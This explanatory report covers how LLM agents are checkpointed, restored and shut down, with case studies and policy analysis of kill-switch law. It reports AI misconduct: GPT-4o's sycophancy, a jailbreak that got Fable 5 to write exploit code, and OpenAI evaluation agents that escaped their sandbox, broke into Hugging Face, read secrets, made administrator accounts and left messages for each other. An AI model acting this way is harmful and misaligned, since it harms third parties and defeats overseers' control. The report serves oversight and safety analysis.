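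A restore alone would not fix many agent failures. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model analyse 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 35 of them, restoring the agents to just before the error would have been enough. In 56, the error was in a plan or policy that the restored agents would have followed again. A note about the failed attempt could stop them from repeating it, but only if an agent recognises the failure. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence of the error before the run failed, and in most of those no agent acted on it.

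### How an agent pays twice

AgentRewind restores files on the agent's computer, but a payment is recorded at the bank. Suppose an agent has approval to send Bob $500. The agent creates a reference number, A, and makes the payment, but the program crashes before saving another checkpoint.

| Event | What the agent's record shows | What the bank's record shows |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Payment approved but not made | No payment |
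| Agent pays | Paid | $500 under reference A |
| Crash and restore | Payment approved but not made | $500 under reference A |
| Agent pays again | Paid | $500 under A and $500 under B |

Bob now has $1,000. The bank's check for duplicates missed the second payment because of its new reference number.

After a restore, a conventional program can avoid making a duplicate payment by sending exactly the same request again. A language model writes the request afresh each time and may make up a different number. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *ACRFence* that tiny rounding differences in the processors can change the output even at the setting meant to remove randomness. When they tested an agent with a simulated bank, all ten trials with a restore produced a duplicate payment, and none of the ten without a restore did.

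A developer could use ordinary code to create the reference number before the checkpoint, so that the restored agent reuses it. This helps only with services that check such numbers. Zheng and colleagues found reports of problems such as repeated tool calls in all 12 agent products and frameworks they surveyed, and none of the 12 guaranteed that an outside action would happen exactly once.

Restoring an agent can also restore a permission it has already used. Suppose a manager gives an agent a single-use approval to delete one customer's data. If someone restores a checkpoint from just before the deletion, the agent has the approval again and no memory of using it. A service that checks only whether the approval is genuine will accept it a second time, possibly for a different customer. In the researchers' tests, a service that kept its own list of used approvals rejected every repeat. A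 service also needs to keep a list of withdrawn approvals, because an agent restored to a point before the withdrawal will still treat them as valid.

### Five faults in a restore

In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five systems that save and restore agents. They ran 347 tasks on each system, restored every run from a randomly chosen checkpoint, and counted how many runs had each kind of fault.

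| Fault | Example | Share of 1,735 runs |
|---|---|---|
| The checkpoint leaves something out | The agent's notes record that it checked a file, but the file comes back in an older, unchecked version | 67% |
| The saved parts come from different moments | The conversation records a successful test, but the files date from before the repair | 28% |
| The outside world has changed | The agent emails documents to someone who has since left the company | 11% |
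| A repeated step turns out differently | A random selection of tests finds a defect the first time and misses it the second | 68% |
| The agent forgets an outside effect | The agent creates a second password, and the first stays active with nobody keeping track of it | 2% |

These figures include any fault that affected something that could change the outcome of the task, whether or not the fault did any harm. Forgotten outside effects were rare mainly because few of the tasks used outside services. An agent that mostly makes payments would have this fault much more often.

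Restore faults depended heavily on what each system saved. E2B, which saves the files and memory of an entire virtual computer, had no cases of missing or mismatched parts. All the mismatches occurred in Cline and another agent, Hermes, which can restore files without fully restoring the accompanying conversation. Even a perfect copy of the computer does not include outside systems such as a bank's, so restoring it does not reverse a payment the agent has already made.

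If an agent records each payment before making it and fails between the two steps, it can avoid paying twice after a restore but miss the payment altogether. Wu and colleagues tested recording actions before and after taking them in 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources, and caused a failure between the two steps. When the action came first, 90 workflows went wrong after the restore, typically because the agent repeated the action. When the record came first, 93 went wrong because the agent skipped an action that had never happened.

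### Keeping the record outside the checkpoint

The remedy that Zheng and colleagues propose is a log of irreversible actions that a restore does not touch. After a restore, a program compares each new tool call with the log and responds in one of three ways:

- If the call has the same purpose as a logged one, the program returns the earlier result without repeating the action. A second request to pay Bob $500 would produce the original receipt.
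- If an important detail has changed, such as the recipient, it blocks the call until someone confirms that the agent is meant to take a different course.
- If the call relies on a used permission, it warns the agent before the call goes through.

The design uses a small language model to judge whether two requests mean the same thing, because their reference numbers and times will differ and an exact comparison would not match them. The model can be wrong, and if the user really does owe Bob two payments of $500, the system might block the second. Zheng and colleagues published the design before building the system, so they had no error rates.

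*Resume Means Resume* (2026) extends the idea with working software that sits between an agent framework and its stored checkpoints. The paper also defines formal, machine-checkable rules for a correct restore and tests five frameworks against them.

A payment can still be missing from the log if the program crashes after the bank accepts it but before the program records the receipt. One solution is to write two entries, "about to pay" before the payment and "paid" afterwards. If the restored agent finds only the first entry, it has to ask the bank whether the payment went through. If the bank offers no way to check, a person has to find out before the agent tries again.

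## Stopping many agents at once and withdrawing a model, 2025 and 2026

Most LLM agents reach their model over the internet, on servers that the model's developer owns or rents. The developer can therefore stop every agent that uses a model by withdrawing the model, or change how they all behave by replacing it with another version. OpenAI went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o in April 2025.

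### Going back to an earlier GPT-4o

The update that OpenAI reversed had made GPT-4o *sycophantic*, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

| Date in April 2025 | Step |
|---|---|
| 24 to 25 | OpenAI releases the update |
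| 26 to 27 | Staff watch how people use it and read their feedback |
| Late on 27 | OpenAI changes the model's standing instructions |
| 28 | OpenAI starts to restore the earlier version |
| 29 | The restoration is largely complete, after about 24 hours |

Changing the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that the company puts in front of every conversation, reduced the problem quickly but left the faulty model in place. The full rollback took about a day because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults. Free users got the old version back before paying users, according to a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reported in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*.

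Noticing the fault took up more of the delay. OpenAI's release checks did not test for sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had found the model's behaviour slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. It later decided that such problems should block a release.

The rollback ended the new flattery but could not remove what people had already read. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million users a week. Suppose one of them asked on Saturday whether to leave a job, received enthusiastic encouragement and resigned on Sunday. The restored model might have advised caution on Tuesday, but the employer could already have accepted the resignation.

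Old answers can also influence the restored model, because if the user continues the same conversation, the model receives the earlier encouragement as input and may build on it. OpenAI could have reduced this risk by marking the affected conversations, as Brown and Patterson's email tool did when it left a note for users whose messages had changed. If the model runs an agent, replacing it also does not reverse the emails the agent has sent or the edits it has made to files.

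### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later the US government barred all foreign nationals from using either version, and Anthropic disabled both for everyone.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a *jailbreak*, a way to get past a model's safeguards. The researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

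The order applied to foreign nationals both inside and outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. It could switch off a model or an account but could not tell which accounts the order covered.

| Time on 12 June (US Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:00 p.m. | Officials telephone Anthropic and give it 90 minutes to take the models down |
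| 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the written order |
| 8:50 p.m. | Anthropic's status page announces the suspension |
| 9:57 p.m. | A test request to Fable 5 still succeeds |
| 9:59 p.m. | The next test request fails |

An Anthropic source quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* described the telephone call. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the time of the order, and IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) preserves the status notice. Willison (2026) made the test requests with a script that called the model about once a minute until it stopped answering.

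On that evidence, the stop took effect 4 hours and 38 minutes after the written order and about nine hours after the call. Willison tested only one account, so other customers may have lost access earlier or later. Anthropic also had to involve the companies that resell its models. Amazon's cloud division announced that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions, according to IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot, its coding assistant.

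A developer can withdraw a model this way only while it controls every copy. If it has published the model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces, anyone can keep running the model on their own computers.

### What happened to customers' work

Willison's request failed and returned an instruction to use Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model that was still available. Programs that called Fable 5 directly, as Willison's did, therefore received an error instead of an answer.

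An error of this kind can leave an action partly completed. Suppose a shop's agent has raised 600 of 1,000 prices by 10% when its next request to the model fails. If the agent's software has kept a list of completed changes, another model can finish the job. Otherwise someone has to check the prices by hand or risk raising some of them twice.

Automatically switching to another model keeps the work going, but leaves a less capable model with a plan it may not be able to carry out. The change can also remain in place after the emergency ends. Cosmic, which runs agents for websites, told customers in *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* that the agents it had moved to Opus 4.8 would stay there until someone switched them back.

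Security teams lost a tool they were using to find flaws in their own software. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, warned in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) that a blunt restriction could slow repairs and push people towards less transparent workarounds. More than 100 technology and security executives asked the government to lift the ban.

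The government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again from 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the order. Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests.

It is doubtful that the stop prevented any harm. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration. Attackers could have used those models throughout the 19 days. Anthropic stood to benefit from that finding, but Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read the Amazon report at the company's request, told Axios that the government's response seemed out of proportion.

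An administration official replied that Mythos surpassed every other model, and a source familiar with the government's thinking said Anthropic could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access itself. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes a security researcher who thought the company had invited the order by advertising how dangerous its model was. These arguments support a short pause while experts examined the jailbreak, since officials had received the report only the night before. They give much weaker support for a 19-day pause, or for cutting off customers whom the government had no reason to suspect.

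### OpenAI's ten-day stop in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents trying to solve a company test of their hacking ability left the closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most of the activity came from a model used only for internal research, so OpenAI could shut it down without cutting off any customers. Even so, ten days passed between the alert that prompted the shutdown and the end of the last known copy. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident, with times in UTC.

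| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an evaluation, and they decide not to stop it |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken over an internal service, and shut the service down |
| 7 July | Hacking evaluations resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool raises an alert |
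| 19 July, 17:37 | Staff begin to stop the active evaluation runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI blocks all new runs of the evaluation |
| 23 July | Staff have reported all work with the model family shut down |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the model and its derivatives |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down one more version from the same family |

The stop came too late for Hugging Face, because the break-in had ended six days before the alert of 19 July. Hugging Face had discovered the break-in independently and announced it on 16 July. The stop latency, measured from the agents' first contact with the internet on 8 July, was 11 days to the first halted run and 21 days to the last version.

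OpenAI had two earlier chances to stop the agents. On 27 June the staff on call had an alert and knew which evaluation had caused it, so the delay was in deciding to act. On 5 July OpenAI took the damaged service offline and withdrew the agents' credentials, but the evaluations resumed two days later and agents got out the day after that. The stop ended too soon, which is one of the unsafe commands on the STPA list.

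On 19 July, 5 hours and 34 minutes passed between the alert and the first attempts to stop the runs. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, and created an administrator account for themselves. Ending the runs would not have removed that account. Early on 20 July, OpenAI's staff deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, ended six programs that agents had started, and disabled 311 storage areas where agents had left messages for one another.

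Such leftovers can also help agents outside the original group. On 19 July, agents using a different model found keys that earlier agents had left in shared storage and used them to regain administrator access. Stopping every agent of one kind is therefore not enough if another kind can use what they left behind. Someone also has to change the passwords and clear the places where agents can leave things for each other.

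The version that OpenAI found on 29 July shows a simpler problem, which is that staff can shut down only the copies they know about. A model is a set of files, and a research laboratory may keep many versions of it for different experiments. This one was handling little traffic, so a search for heavy use could easily have missed it. OpenAI does not explain why it ordered a further stop on 25 July when staff had already reported the whole family shut down. The later steps show that when staff report a shutdown as complete, someone needs to check it independently, for example by searching every server for the model's files.

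OpenAI then moved the affected versions to restricted storage and removed the copies from their original locations. It is also building a tool that can find and halt evaluations across the company by type of agent, task or workload. In July, staff had to stop the runs and disable the evaluation in separate steps.

### Thirty minutes to rule out a false alarm

Under OpenAI's new rules, monitoring programs examine agents' written reasoning and actions for signs of trouble, such as an attempt to get around a security control. The company aims to notify its security and research staff within 30 minutes of a detection. A severe alert pages them at any hour, and they can end the experiment at once. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are now expected to pause the activity.

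Under the new rules, staff would have needed a reason to let the 27 June evaluation continue, rather than a reason to stop it. OpenAI is also working on a system that would end an evaluation automatically if nobody answered the page, similar to how a car under Regulation 157 brakes to a standstill when its driver does not respond.

If both periods run to their limits, about an hour passes between detection and the order to pause. That is much faster than on 19 July, but still slow compared with how fast an agent can act. The agent at PocketOS deleted a database and its backups in nine seconds. The hour also doesn't include the time before a monitor detects something.

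OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, though it made this estimate afterwards, when it knew what to look for. Staff had received an alert on 27 June and let the evaluation run, so an earlier page might have changed nothing by itself. The duty to pause would probably have mattered more than the extra warning.

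Pausing whenever there is doubt will stop many harmless experiments. Whether that is worthwhile depends on three numbers: the probability p that an alert is real, the harm H that a pause would prevent if it is, and the cost C of the pause. Pausing is worth it on average if

p × H > C

Suppose pausing an evaluation costs $20,000 in computing and staff time, and a real incident would cost $10 million. Pausing is then worthwhile if more than one alert in 500 is real. Pausing a model that customers depend on might cost them $5 million, and would be worthwhile for the same incident only if more than half of alerts were real. A rule for pausing that suits a laboratory could therefore be a bad one for a commercial service.

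The formula leaves out how false alarms affect people. Staff who have dismissed 499 alerts may not look closely at the next one. Citigroup's trader clicked past 711 lines of warnings, and Uber held back its test car's brakes because the company feared false alarms. A 30-minute limit could make this worse by giving tired staff a reason to call an alert false just before the deadline. OpenAI can limit the damage by pausing only the run that caused the alert, provided other runs cannot reach the same shared storage.

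### Kill switches for a company's own agents

A business that runs agents on another company's model needs its own way to stop them, preferably without stopping everyone else's, because it cannot wait for the developer to withdraw the model. The security company CrowdStrike and MuleSoft, a part of Salesforce that connects companies' software, both market such controls.

The reach of such a switch depends on where it is installed. CrowdStrike's software runs on its customers' computers, where it can end a program or cut a machine off from the network, but it cannot end a job that an agent has already started on another company's server. MuleSoft's gateways carry requests between programs, so a gateway can refuse an agent's next request to the payroll system, but not a request that takes another route. Similarly, an exchange's kill switch blocks a firm's orders only on that exchange. To stop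 them all, a business would therefore need a list of its agents, including any that employees have installed without asking, and of every route those agents can use.

A central switch is also a single point of failure. In July 2024 a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. A kill switch used by mistake could cause a similar outage. A switch that can stop every agent in a hospital or a bank needs strict limits on who can use it, and the organization needs a plan for the work those agents leave unfinished.

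### The stop function in EU law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. Under its stop-button rule, the stop must bring the system "to a halt in a safe state", so an off switch alone is not enough. For an agent halfway through a set of payments, a safe state might mean finishing or reversing the current payment before stopping.

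Whether the duty applies depends on what a system is used for. An agent generally counts as high-risk if it screens job applicants or assesses people's creditworthiness, but not if it sorts email. An agent like the one that deleted Summer Yue's messages would probably fall outside Article 14.

The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that EU lawmakers negotiated that year moves the start to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

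Article 14 of the Act covers the ability of the person overseeing a single system to stop it. Article 93 lets the European Commission request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, which is closer to what happened to Fable 5.

### The US AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The bill, H.R. 9917, would require the largest AI companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so.

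According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers a system only if training it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year for the bill to apply.

The sponsors' draft of 13 July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), lists what a company must be able to do: stop the model from running, end all access to it, suspend particular users or patterns of use, and shut the system down. DHS could issue an order after any of these incidents:

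- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- It hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the draft calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

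The company would have to report an incident within 15 days. An order would have to be proportionate, and could require less than a full shutdown. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, warn users as far as practicable and confirm that it had complied. DHS would then verify compliance by inspection or audit. Such a check might have found the version that OpenAI overlooked until 29 July.

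A company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, and DHS would have five days to decide, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. Violations would cost up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an order. A company that only just met the revenue threshold would earn about $1.4 million a day from its system, so defying an order could cost it nearly 15 times that.

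| | EU AI Act, Article 14 | US AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Law, with duties from December 2027 | Bill in a House committee |
| Covers | AI in high-risk uses | Very expensive systems with large revenue |
| Who can order a stop | The person overseeing the system | The company or DHS |
| What stops | One system in use | A model, for some or all users |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an order |

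### What the bill would miss

The bill might not have applied to the incident that prompted it. A covered incident must happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and Broadband Breakfast notes that the break-in began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. The draft defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, so DHS could argue that the test was no longer controlled once the agents had left the test environment. But the research model had no outside customers and so no revenue of its own.

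The revenue test could also exempt a new model when its developer knows least about it. Fable 5, released in June 2026, had earned nothing in 2025. Whether it would count depends on whether DHS treated it as a new system or part of an older one. DHS would have to update these definitions every year and could close the gap.

The draft bill is otherwise very broad, and it sets no minimum harm for a loss-of-control scenario. OpenAI did not intend GPT-4o to flatter people, so a regulator might describe the flattery as an unintended goal. The main protection against an excessive response would then be the requirement that an order be proportionate.

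The 15-day reporting period is far too long for a fast incident. DHS could learn of an incident sooner from the company or the victims, but the draft doesn't require the company to stop the system in the meantime. For the first hours, the response would still depend on the company's own monitors and staff.

### For and against a government switch

Lieu argues that powerful systems can "go rogue" or resist human intervention, and that the government needs clear authority to shut them down. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, quoted in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), adds that no law guarantees that companies can shut their systems down. OpenAI's experience supports requiring companies to have this ability and checking that they do, since OpenAI wanted to stop its own model but missed a version.

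The withdrawal of Fable 5 is the best evidence for critics of sudden shutdowns, although they were objecting to the June order, not the bill. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, told Bloomberg Government that companies would end up competing for political favour instead of customers. A person familiar with the episode described it to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime". An unnamed legal expert warned that AI companies might stop cooperating voluntarily with a government that took such drastic action based on tests the companies believed were inaccurate.

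A shutdown could also endanger people who depend on the model. If a hospital used an agent to check prescriptions for dangerous combinations, withdrawing its model on a Friday evening would remove that check until staff found a replacement. Under the draft, DHS would have to consider this kind of disruption when it writes the rules, and consider requiring companies to be able to move customers to a backup or an earlier version. The draft does not require a notice period, and waiting for one to end would defeat the purpose of an emergency shutdown. Hospitals and other users would still need their own fallback.

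The bill would give companies clearer rules than they had in June. Anthropic supports letting the government block unsafe releases under a transparent process set out in law. However, the June order relied on export controls, which the draft does not limit. The Amazon jailbreak would probably not have counted as an incident under the bill, because researchers found it and nobody had reported any harm. The government could therefore have withdrawn Fable 5 in the same way even if the bill had been law.

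In late November 2026 the bill was still in the House Committee on Homeland Security. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected as their caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January. If Congress does not pass it by then, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.
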